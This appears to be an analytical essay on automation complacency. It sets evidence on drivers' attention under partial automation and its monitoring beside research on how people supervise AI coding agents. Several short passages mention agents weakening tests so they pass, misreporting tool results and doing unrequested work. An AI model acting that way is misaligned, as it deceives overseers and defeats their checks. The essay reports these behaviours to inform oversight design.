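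Tesla owners are also a self-selected group, and they decide when to use Autopilot. People who enjoy delegating the driving may be more willing to look away in any car, and drivers may turn Autopilot on when the road is quiet and looking away seems safe. Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing moments just before and after a driver switches Autopilot on, because the driver and the road are the same. They still can't tell whether the driver would have looked down at that moment anyway.

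### Separating experience from a better system

Volvo updated Pilot Assist twice during the trial, which allowed a rough comparison between versions. After the first update, in June 2017, a researcher found that the steering stayed on more continuously past exits and through tunnels and curves. The second, in July 2018, added more urgent warnings when drivers took their hands off the wheel. Group A drove the original version, group B drove the version with the first update, and group C drove the version with both.

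Group B had better steering than group A but was about as distracted at the start, which suggests that better steering hadn't made drivers careless. Group B also hardly used the system. Group C was more distracted, but the researchers had also recruited its members from people who drove at least 100 miles a week on highways. Its training emphasized the system's benefits, while groups A and B had heard mostly about the limits. Group C then drove more than twice as many hours as either of the other groups and was somewhat more distracted even in manual driving. Reagan and colleagues suggest that spending a lot of time on roads where the system works well may have made these drivers relax sooner. The trial can't separate that explanation from the others.

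Carsten and colleagues conclude that drivers are less attentive with assisted steering than in manual driving, and less attentive still when they may take their hands off the wheel. They are unsure whether this holds for British drivers, who are generally less likely than North Americans to do other things while driving. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that people in a driving simulator responded to hazards later with hands-off automation than when driving themselves, and had less time to spare before a collision.

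A 2013 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues covered 18 studies of automation in process control, aviation and similar work outside driving. More automation improved routine performance, but operators became less aware of the situation and had more trouble recovering when something went wrong.

These comparisons concern how much of the job the machine does, whereas the popular claim is about how often it fails at the same job. A car that steers and brakes but makes frequent mistakes may keep its driver very alert, as in Koopman's example of the car that misses half of all stop signs. To measure the effect of failure rate, researchers would need to randomly assign drivers to versions of one system that fail at different rates, then follow them for months, which none of the field studies above did. Those studies give reasonable evidence that many drivers do more unrelated tasks at the wheel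 once they are used to partial automation, but much weaker evidence about how much a more reliable system adds to this distraction.

### Volvo's test-track experiment

Drivers can miss a failure without looking away, as the Volvo experiment that O'Connor cited shows. That experiment, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), tested 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on driving automation. Each sat at the wheel of an XC90 that drove itself around a test track near Gothenburg, following another car at up to 70 km/h.

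The automation worked almost perfectly for half an hour. Participants then had a chance to see an obstacle in the road, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, before the car in front hid it again. Some seconds later, that car swerved and revealed the obstacle about three seconds ahead. Participants could steer or brake at any time.

In the first of three experiments, 30 participants received brief instructions to supervise the car, but no reminders during the drive. The researchers also told them that the car could drive itself for the whole trip and asked them to keep their hands off the wheel. Every participant looked away from the road for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 looked away for more than eight. One gazed at the middle of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

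In this experiment, the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Six people steered, but only one did so before the braking began. It's impossible to say how many of the others would have crashed if the car had not braked.

The second experiment removed the automatic braking. Its 16 participants read a two-page manual that explained the car's limitations and their duty to supervise it, and they received warnings if they looked away too much. This time, nobody looked away for longer than eight seconds. About halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane, and six people did not correct it. Fifteen minutes later, five people hit the garbage bag. All five had their eyes on the road for the last five seconds before impact, and none had a hand on the wheel in the last 15 seconds.

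The drift should have warned the participants that the car could make mistakes. Victor and colleagues suggest that the participants may not have connected a steering error with a failure to avoid an obstacle, or that 15 minutes of good driving may have restored their trust.

For the third experiment, 60 people had half an hour of training, mostly between a day and two weeks before the drive. The training included a video about an obstacle that the car would not detect, and explained that the driver had to brake or steer around it. During the drive, all 60 received warnings to look at the road, and half also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen people crashed: nine of the 30 who had to hold the wheel and seven of the 30 who did not. The difference is too small to suggest that holding the wheel made crashes more likely, but it clearly did not stop people from crashing.

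Across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 participants (28%) crashed. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor et al., 2021) later examined how these 76 people had reacted. Those who crashed generally reacted later at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never touched the wheel. Everyone who crashed reported high trust in the car. In interviews, almost all of them said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them it might not.

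One participant was about to steer around the garbage bag but held back, mistakenly thinking the car would do it. This is closer to automation bias than to complacency, because the participant had seen the bag and knew it had to be avoided.

Attention still made a difference. In the third experiment, 38% of the people who crashed glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. A separate analysis, which Pipkorn and colleagues summarize, found that 70% of all those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road earlier in the drive. Trusting the car may lead people to look at the road less and act later. If so, a system that measures where drivers look could identify some of the people at risk but would miss others.

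The experiment doesn't show how much automation contributed to the 28% figure, because nobody faced the obstacle while driving manually. The participants also knew they were in a study on an empty track with researchers in the car, and some said hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous. They rated their trust after the event, so those who had failed to brake might have explained it by saying they had trusted the car. Since everyone drove a highly reliable system, the experiment can't show whether a less reliable one would have kept them more alert.

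### Evidence that drivers may cope

On the Volvo track, 72% of participants avoided the obstacle. Some evidence from public roads is also less worrying than the results for secondary tasks. McDonnell and colleagues (2023), whose work Reagan and colleagues discuss, measured the mental workload of people who were new to partial automation. At first, their workload was about the same with the system on as in manual driving, but after six weeks of using the cars, it was higher with the system on. If experienced users had stopped supervising, one would expect it to be lower. Workload with the system on did fall over the six weeks on one type of road, a simple interstate, where drivers are also most likely to get bored.

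More secondary tasks don't necessarily mean more crashes. A driver who eats a sandwich while the car keeps its lane and following distance should be safer than one who eats while steering with one hand. Partial automation makes driving safer overall if this protection outweighs the risk from the extra distraction it encourages. Research on manual driving has repeatedly linked higher crash risk to secondary tasks that occupy the driver's eyes and hands, but that risk could be larger or smaller under partial automation.

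Reagan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear whether drivers are safer with partial automation than without it. Investigators have linked fatal crashes to inattention, but those cases don't show how often the system prevented a crash. Data were also limited because only about 4% of registered vehicles in the United States had both adaptive cruise control and lane centring in 2022.

There is much better evidence that crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking reduce crashes. These features activate briefly when a collision is near, and the driver does the rest of the driving. Many cars with partial automation also have them, so if these cars crash less often than older models, emergency braking may be the reason.

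### Failure rates and miss rates

Even if drivers do watch a better system less closely, the better system may still be safer. Suppose an automated system carries out N tasks, fails at a fraction f of them, and its supervisor misses a fraction m of the failures. The number of uncaught failures is

N × f × m.

Making the system more reliable lowers f. If the supervisor becomes less attentive as a result, m rises. The table gives invented figures for 10,000 tasks.

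| Failures | Miss rate | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 33 | 10% | 3.3 |
| 33 | 30% | 9.9 |
| 33 | 50% | 16.5 |

If a system fails 100 times and its supervisor misses 10% of the failures, ten go uncaught. If engineers then cut the number of failures to 33 and the supervisor stays as attentive as before, only about three go uncaught. But if the miss rate triples to 30%, about ten go uncaught, almost the same as before the improvement. At 50%, the improved system leaves more failures uncaught than the original did.

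Inattention outweighs the gain from better automation only if the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. Here the failure rate falls by a factor of about three, so the miss rate has to more than triple before the total number of missed failures increases. Evidence that drivers pay less attention to better automation therefore doesn't show that it is more dangerous, unless the drop in attention is large enough to outweigh the reduction in failures.

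The harm from inattention is also limited, because a supervisor can't miss more than 100% of failures. A supervisor who starts by missing 10% can get at most ten times worse. If the system originally failed 100 times per 10,000 tasks, ten of those failures went uncaught. Once it fails fewer than ten times per 10,000 tasks, fewer failures go uncaught than before, even if the supervisor misses all of them. The danger is greatest before that point, when the system has improved enough for the supervisor to stop paying attention but still fails often enough to need supervision.

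This range is narrower when the supervisor is less reliable at the start. As an illustration, if drivers of a real car missed 28% of its failures (the share of participants who crashed on the Volvo track), their miss rate could rise less than fourfold before reaching 100%. If engineers then cut the number of failures to a quarter, fewer would go uncaught than before, even if every driver stopped watching.

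The field studies don't supply the numbers for a real calculation, because they measured how much time drivers spent on secondary tasks, not how often they missed problems. Group A's share of time on such tasks with Pilot Assist more than tripled during the month, but a driver who takes a bite of food and looks up again may still catch a problem. And drivers on the test track missed a hazard they were looking at, which a count of secondary tasks would not show.

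The calculation also shows why experience and better engineering need separate treatment. Each group in the Volvo trial used a single version of the software, so the car did not become more reliable as its drivers relaxed. When f stays the same, any increase in m means more uncaught failures. When a manufacturer improves the software, f falls, so uncaught failures may rise or fall even if m increases.

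Two other effects could make the better system look worse. Engineers may fix the obvious failures first and leave those that are hard for a person to spot, which would raise the miss rate even if the supervisor's attention did not change. People may also use a better system more. If the system with 33 failures per 10,000 tasks is given 20,000 tasks and its supervisor misses 30% of the failures, about 20 go uncaught, twice as many as with the old system. For a car, whether that is a loss depends on how many mistakes the driver would have made on those extra trips without automation.

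## Whether people who supervise AI agents lose attention in the same way

People who supervise AI agents would be losing attention in the same way as drivers if they checked an agent's work less closely as they gained experience or as the agent became more reliable, and then missed a larger share of its errors.

The field studies of drivers did not measure the second condition, which matters because someone who reads less may be skipping only harmless steps. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a person's presence alone is not enough. They add that researchers do not yet understand what makes oversight effective.

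### Recruiters with better and worse advice

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform and randomly assigned them AI advice of different quality. None of the driving field studies randomly varied how reliable the software was.

Each recruiter read 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew which decisions were correct. One group had no AI. The others had AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and their instructions gave its approximate accuracy. The recruiters began with four applications without AI and eight practice ones with it, and learned after each whether they had been right. They then judged 32 more without feedback, with a bonus of up to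 $20 for accuracy.

Dell'Acqua predicted that better software could lead to worse decisions, and used a simple model to explain why. After seeing the AI's advice, a recruiter believes with probability p that the candidate is good. Checking the application properly reveals the truth but costs effort C, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. A recruiter who checks therefore gets 1 − C, while one who goes with the likelier answer gets p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Checking is worthwhile only if

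C < p < 1 − C.

Suppose C is 0.2. If the AI leaves the recruiter 70% sure that a candidate is good, the recruiter checks and is always right. If a better AI leaves the recruiter 85% sure, checking is no longer worth the effort, and the recruiter is wrong 15% of the time. The recruiter's choice is sensible, but the employer gets worse decisions. The model assumes that anyone who makes the effort is always right, an assumption Dell'Acqua made to keep the mathematics simple.

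The table gives his estimates for the last 32 applications. The estimates exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check and adjust for differences between recruiters.

| AI advice | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20.2 seconds |
| Right about 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30.2 seconds |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74.4% | 18.8 seconds |
| Always right | 84.8% | 18.8 seconds |

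The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% software spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% software, although they did not open significantly more of its contents. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance. Recruiters with the worse software did better on a second scale that also accounted for their confidence, but this result was only borderline statistically significant.

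Despite the paper's title, the 85% software did not clearly make recruiters less attentive. Recruiters who had it spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. Only the group with the 75% software behaved differently, and knowing that it was unreliable seems to have made them more careful than usual. In Dell'Acqua's estimates, recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than recruiters without any, although Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* claims they made worse ones.

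Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Mollick's account and raises a more serious problem, which is that the software that was 85% accurate would have scored about ten points higher alone than the recruiters did with it. Inattention can't explain this shortfall, since a recruiter who accepted every recommendation without looking would have scored about 85%, so these recruiters must have overruled a lot of good advice. Even the group with the perfect software, who had read that it was almost never wrong, got about 15% of decisions wrong, always by overruling it.

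Collins also points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentages. They described the better software as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the worse software as performing "well" with "some". The recruiters may have reacted to the wording. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

Dell'Acqua's main results do not include a miss rate, the share of the software's errors that recruiters accepted. The overall accuracy figures combine two kinds of mistake, accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice. Raising the software's accuracy from 75% to 85% cuts its errors from 25 to 15 in every 100, so the miss rate would have to rise by more than two-thirds before more errors got through. The overall accuracy figures can't show whether it rose that much.

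The experiment also shows that spending less time doesn't always mean doing worse. In the first half of the scored applications, recruiters with the 75% software took about 12 seconds longer than those without AI. In the second half they took only about 8 seconds longer, yet their advantage in accuracy hardly changed. Dell'Acqua suggests that recruiters may have got tired but also learned to work more efficiently. A company that timed its employees' reviews of an agent's work could mistake this greater efficiency for fatigue.

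In 2026 the HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua is a researcher, presented the experiment with recruiters as relevant to agents that write code and manage inboxes. The experiment applies better to people who answer permission prompts than to people who watch an agent work, because a recruiter has to decide on every application before anything happens.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

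People who use agents at work can decide how much to check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how Claude Code users' choices vary with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

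The figures for automatic approval look like complacency, with users no longer checking each step because the agent usually works. Drivers in the Volvo trial similarly let go of the wheel more often after a few weeks. Anthropic, however, thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to intervening when needed, and it takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that they are still monitoring the agent. Interruptions nearly doubled, but that is only four more per hundred turns.

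Approval rates can't show which explanation is right, because they depend on the agent as well as the supervisor. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A careful supervisor refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A careless one who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the harmful ones. If the agent improves and makes only ten harmful requests in 1,000, the careful supervisor's approval rate rises to 99%, even though they are just as attentive. The 93% approval rate that Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* calls "the headline number" could therefore come from either careful or careless supervision.

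Interruptions are better evidence, since a user who interrupts has at least noticed something. But when Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of them. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases the user had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input even if nobody was watching more closely.

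These data have two further problems as a measure of attention. The users in the comparison had all signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the results on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start, as the Volvo drivers who kept using Pilot Assist may have been the ones who liked it. The published figures also don't show that the people who stopped approving actions are the same people who interrupt more.

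Most of these users were also unlike a driver on a long motorway journey, because the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is too short for a vigilance decrement. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes in early January 2026, although the cutoff for the longest one in a thousand had been under 25 minutes the previous autumn. During such a long turn, the user must either watch for a long time with little to do or stop watching.

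Claude Code usage by Anthropic's own staff provides some evidence that less intervention can go with better results. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If staff had simply become careless, failures might have increased. However, nobody counted the errors that users missed, and because Claude also judged whether each task had succeeded, it could have missed the same silent failures.

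### What developers do instead of watching

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025 about how they supervise them. Twelve used agents daily. These developers rarely watched an agent at work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning as it ran. They put their effort into preparing the work and reviewing the result. To prepare, they wrote instructions, agreed a plan with the agent and broke the job into small pieces, and one kept a list of things the agent must never delete.

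Dhanorkar and colleagues think the developers didn't watch much because the tasks were so small. When an agent finishes a simple task quickly, there is little to watch, and the developer can inspect the result afterwards. Drivers can't split a journey into small tasks and check each one after it is done.

The interviews cast some doubt on Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users actively monitor their agents. When these developers noticed a problem during a run, it was usually from an indirect sign, such as the agent taking unusually long. An agent that does the wrong thing at its normal speed gives no such sign. Stepping in did not always work either. One developer found that giving a straying agent the right information did not bring it back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

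Most of the checking therefore happened in review, where the developers took four shortcuts. They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming that the agent had followed it. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the code, summaries and explanations for anything odd. And when they didn't know a subject, they trusted the agent. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

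Anyone who relies on test results will miss an agent weakening a test until it passes, and anyone who checks only the plan will miss the agent departing from it. Another developer compared the agent's changes with the agent's own explanation of them, which can't reveal a mistake that affects both. The Go developer's review shows that reading everything may not be enough, just as looking at the road was not enough on the Volvo test track. But the drivers knew what to do about an obstacle, whereas the developer may not have been able to recognize a bad line of Go.

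But the developers adjusted their checks to how much a mistake would matter, which is different from complacency. One who worked on software that other teams depended on read and approved every line. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes made only for a demonstration.

While analysing the interviews, one researcher saw the shortcuts as risky and another saw them as ways of coping. They settled the question by looking at why developers used the shortcuts, and concluded that they were necessary adaptations to more output than anyone could read. This is a fair account of the developers' motives, but it doesn't measure how many errors got through.

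The interviews are weak evidence that people who supervise AI agents lose attention in the same way as drivers. They took place at one point in time, so they can't show that scrutiny declined, and they relied on developers' self-reports. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews are more useful for showing where scrutiny is limited, and so where an experimenter might look for missed errors.

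### Too little to do and too many requests

Unlike a driver on a quiet motorway, who has too little to do, the developers had more code to review than they could read closely. Whenever an agent fixed one fault, they felt they had to review everything again, because the fix might have changed something else. Either problem can lead a supervisor to miss an error, so a company could not tell from the miss rate alone which one it has.

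Some evidence suggests that heavy checking is tiring. Hallsworth cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers, in which people who spent a lot of effort overseeing AI reported 12% more mental fatigue. Those who could confidently hand repetitive tasks to AI felt better. Demanding jobs may involve both more oversight and more fatigue, so the survey doesn't prove that the oversight caused the fatigue.

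An overloaded supervisor needs fewer and better requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent should complete a logical unit of work before presenting it for review, with software checking whatever needs no human judgement. Hallsworth suggests limiting how many AI systems one person supervises. Many users also seem to want fewer interruptions. In a survey of 21 experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two more wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. Yet 13 of the 21 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, so confidence in the agents' safety does not explain the preference for fewer interruptions.

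A bored supervisor needs more to do. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. Hallsworth recommends deliberate practice of the work the AI has taken over.

Fixing one problem can cause the other. A company that adds confirmation prompts to keep a bored supervisor alert may train that person to approve without reading. Removing prompts to relieve an overloaded supervisor may leave that person watching an agent that almost never needs them. Claude Code users who switch to automatic approval accept this second risk in return for fewer prompts. That may well be worthwhile, but only if they review the result or have another way to catch errors.

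Hallsworth describes another influence on supervisors that has no close equivalent in a car. A language model's explanations are fluent and sound as if it is checking its own work, but its statements of confidence are often unreliable. A supervisor who believes these statements may see no need to check the work, while one who has stopped believing them may become exhausted by checking everything.

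### Whether people will adapt

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and will fade. People learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may learn how far to trust agents too. A company that designs around today's difficulties may therefore be planning for a short transition.

Their first reply is that agents are a different kind of tool from search engines, which return results for the user to evaluate. An agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorize, often as part of a long plan that the user must keep in mind. This is true for someone who supervises a long task as it runs, but the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had largely avoided that job by giving agents small tasks and reviewing the results. The comparison with search engines doesn't account for users who change what they have to supervise.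 Passi, who helped write both papers, presumably knows this, and the papers are compatible if agent users will no longer be able to keep tasks small as the work gets longer.

The second reply is that people who use AI already report trouble staying engaged, and that a brain-activity study found reduced connectivity in people using a language model. The reports deserve attention, but people can find a job dull and still do it well. The participants in the brain study were writing essays, so it provides little evidence about whether a person would notice an agent deleting the wrong file.

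Mitchell and colleagues also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. They cite research in which improving a model's reasoning made it more likely to invent tools or misreport tool results. This is their best point, because a supervisor's experience is only useful while the agent keeps making the same kinds of mistakes. Someone who has learned to look for invented function names benefits little from that habit once the agent starts misreading the requirements instead. But rapid improvement may also mean fewer errors to catch, so supervisors won't necessarily miss more of them.

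The driving evidence gives the objection little support. Over a month, some of the Volvo drivers adapted to Pilot Assist by doing more secondary tasks. People adapt to the consequences they notice, so a driver who looks away without incident comes to believe that looking away is safe.

Agent users sometimes learn from failures they can see. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that letting an agent work unsupervised had produced inconsistent technical decisions across a project, and called it "a hard lesson". Another had noticed that after half an hour or an hour of work, agents start doing things nobody asked for. But a developer who skims a change and misses a bug may not find out for months, if ever, and may meanwhile skim hundreds more changes without any apparent harm.

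## What driver monitoring achieved and where it fell short

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with driver monitoring, which uses sensors to check whether a driver is engaged and warns the driver when they are not. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) points out that no car on the market can detect what a driver is thinking. The car has to infer attention from the driver's hands, head or eyes, and any of these can be misleading.

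### From sensor to lockout

Many cars monitor the driver by measuring steering torque, the turning force applied to the wheel. This method may miss a driver who rests both hands on the wheel without turning it, and it registers a driver as present who is reading a phone but nudges the wheel now and then. Carsten and colleagues add that torque-based warnings come late because the computer has to assess the force over time. Touch sensors in the rim are faster, and one manufacturer claims its sensor can tell a full grip from a finger's touch in under half a second.

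Other cars have a camera that estimates where the driver's eyes are pointing, or uses the position of the head when it can't track the eyes. The software checks for long glances away from the road and repeated short ones. Strong sunlight, dark glasses or the steering wheel can block the camera's view, and Koopman describes drivers who hold a phone above the wheel so that they seem to be watching the road. A driver may also look straight ahead while thinking about something else. Mental distraction narrows the spread of a driver's glances, but carmakers told a European Commission working group that current technology could not detect this.

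When the system infers inattention, it usually starts with a mild warning and escalates. In the 2020 Tesla Model 3s that Mueller and colleagues studied, Autopilot first showed a small grey icon of hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly, without any sound. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and a tone sounded. Two more tones followed, and then a continuous one as the car slowed and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the drive. The timing varied with the road and the driver's behaviour, and the system skipped the middle stages three times.

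A driver who ignores warnings for that long is either in distress or misusing the system. Slowing the car makes a collision less severe in both cases, and some cars also call for help. The lockout deters misuse.

UN Regulation 79, which covers steering assistance, lets a driver go a full minute without touching the wheel before the assistance switches off. A visual warning must appear after 15 seconds and a sound after 30. In the United States, Carsten and colleagues report delays of up to 70 seconds with some Tesla and Hyundai systems. When they wrote in 2023, a UN task force was still discussing the rules for driver control assistance systems that became Regulation 171. One possibility was to permit hands-free driving, for which carmakers rely on cameras to monitor the driver. EU law requires distraction warnings on all new vehicles from July 2026, with or without partial automation.

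Even a warning that comes after 15 seconds can be too late. In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a semi-trailer ten seconds after its driver switched on Autopilot, and the driver died. The car's sensors had registered no hands on the wheel, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, as cited in *Requirements for Monitoring Inattention of the Responsible Human in an Autonomous Vehicle* (DiMatteo, Berry and Czarnecki, 2020).

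### A month of Autopilot warnings

Mueller and colleagues at IIHS and MIT's AgeLab lent Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each had about an hour and a half of training and then used the car for a month. Together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Drivers stopped 98% of these warnings at the silent first stage.

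| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Warnings that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Warnings that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

First-stage warnings became 26% more frequent and escalated warnings 64% less frequent. A favourable interpretation is that drivers learned to respond before a lapse went on too long. Mueller told IIHS that escalating reminders are "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior", but she wants better safeguards to ensure the change means more attentive driving.

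On an unfavourable reading, drivers learned the smallest response that would silence the warning. IIHS president David Harkey said that if a system trains people to think attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do that. Drivers ended about two-thirds of the warnings by nudging the wheel, occasionally with a knee. They ended another 14% by turning a scroll wheel, which the car also accepted as engagement.

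The changes in behaviour around each warning support this second reading. By the fourth week, the share of time with both hands off the wheel had risen by 33 percentage points, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving by nine. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a warning stopped.

Multiplying the number of warnings by their average length gives about 62 minutes of active warnings in the first week and 60 in the fourth. Drivers seem to have spent about the same total time under warnings, but in shorter stretches. Shorter lapses could still be safer, because longer ones are more likely to end in a crash. But IIHS cautions that short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them is of little use.

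A permission prompt that a person can dismiss with one keystroke has the same weakness as a warning that a driver can dismiss with one nudge of the steering wheel. The person can respond without looking at what the agent is about to do.

The study can't show whether the warnings made drivers more or less attentive overall, because it measured attention only during the warnings and the ten seconds on either side, not over whole trips. Nobody drove without warnings for comparison, and drivers might have become more distracted anyway as they got used to Autopilot, as some of the Volvo drivers seem to have done with their system. The cars also monitored drivers only through steering-wheel torque, since Autopilot did not yet use the cabin camera for monitoring. Newer Teslas do use it, so results for them might differ.

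### Who reached the last stage

Four of the 14 drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. Over the month, lockouts became rarer and the driver with 12 responded faster. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the last stage deters serious misuse, but their evidence comes mostly from one person, so it is closer to a case study than a trend.

The warnings picked out the more distracted drivers to some extent. The odds of escalation rose by 9% for every ten-point increase in the share of time spent on unrelated activities, and fell by 15% for every ten-point increase in the share of time with two hands on the wheel. But in eight of the nine lockouts where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel when the first warning appeared. Those drivers were touching the wheel without applying enough torque to register on the sensor, and then failed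 to respond to increasingly loud alerts.

Three of the four drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip, in two cases two seconds after the lockout. They may not have seen or understood the notice. George McGee habitually cleared his strikeouts by shifting briefly into Park, as described in the Benavides case, which suggests that a lockout does little to deter a driver who can end it in a few seconds.

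Lockouts also happen outside studies. In an IIHS survey that Carsten and colleagues cite, 44% of General Motors Super Cruise users and 38% of Autopilot users said they had experienced one. The survey also shows that warning counts are hard to interpret. Among users of Nissan's ProPilot Assist, 38% said they had never received an inattention warning, compared with 10% for Super Cruise and 16% for Autopilot. ProPilot shares the steering with the driver, which may keep people engaged. But a less sensitive monitor would also produce fewer warnings, and the three systems may attract different kinds of driver.

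### Rating the safeguards

IIHS tested 14 partial automation systems and rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). In the tests, engineers rather than ordinary drivers covered the camera lens, hid the driver's face, looked down, took their hands off the wheel, or held a foam block about the size of a phone. None of the systems reacted correctly to all of these, although Ford's two systems came close.

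To meet the requirements for warnings, a car must combine two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within ten seconds after the driver disengages. Within 20 seconds, it must add a third kind or start slowing down. If the driver still does not respond, it must start slowing within 35 seconds, call for help, and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive. In one test of Lexus's Teammate, the only system that IIHS rated acceptable, the alerts began after four seconds and the slowdown after 16. Seven systems had not combined two kinds of alert after 15 seconds. Two Genesis systems and a second Lexus system took no emergency action.

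In IIHS's table, Super Cruise has the top grade for its warnings and emergency procedures but the bottom grade for detecting inattention. Good warnings are of limited use if the car doesn't detect that the driver needs them. The overall grades also cover matters such as seat belts and automatic lane changes. Ford's hands-free BlueCruise was rated poor overall despite grades of acceptable for driver monitoring and good for warnings.

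IIHS expected rapid improvement, since every category had at least one system that did well and some fixes needed only a software update. But in January 2026, its list still contained only the original 14 systems, and the two Tesla entries used software from before the December 2023 recall. We can therefore learn little from the ratings about how newer cars would perform, and they don't measure whether a better-rated system makes real drivers more attentive.

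### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, EA22-002, combined crash analysis with vehicle tests and research on how people used the cars, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). According to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*, the investigators reviewed roughly 1,000 crashes and identified at least 13 that were fatal. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it concluded that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings had been insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision.

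By then, Tesla had recalled about two million cars. In its December 2023 filing, the company accepted that the "prominence and scope" of Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add more warnings through a software update. Teslarati reported that, under the update, drivers who repeatedly failed to show "continuous and sustained driving responsibility" would eventually lose access to Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot.

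On the day it closed the first investigation, NHTSA opened another, RQ24009, to find out whether the remedy worked. It was concerned about crashes in updated cars, and that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the new attentiveness checks and the period over which they sampled the driver's behaviour. A carmaker that can change its monitoring overnight can also weaken it, so regulators have to keep checking after a recall.

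In its preliminary work, NHTSA counted 20 crashes of cars with the remedial update installed. It also tested the warnings and found that the update made no difference to when they began if the cabin camera was obscured. This suggests that covering the camera could defeat at least part of the improvement, but it provides little evidence about cars whose camera has a clear view.

NHTSA attributed five of the 20 crashes to drivers who accidentally overrode the steering, which turned off Autosteer but left cruise control on. Autopilot's torque check requires drivers to turn the wheel slightly, so it could conceivably contribute to this kind of mistake. The 20 crashes alone don't show whether the remedy failed. NHTSA would also need to know how far the updated cars had travelled with Autopilot on, and how often similar cars had crashed before the update.

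Tesla had installed the remedy in 98.8% of the recalled cars by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure measures how many cars received the update, which may not have made drivers more attentive.

### Missed lapses and false alarms

Stricter monitoring would catch more inattention but also produce more false alarms. DiMatteo and colleagues explain this trade-off using recall, the share of inattentive spells that the monitor detects, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. In a driving simulator study with 73 participants, one algorithm achieved 76% recall and 70% precision.

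Suppose a driver's attention lapses 100 times. The first row of the table uses those two percentages, and the second uses invented figures for a more sensitive setting, with 95% recall and 38% precision.

| Setting | Lapses caught | Lapses missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 24 | 33 |
| More sensitive | 95 | 5 | 155 |

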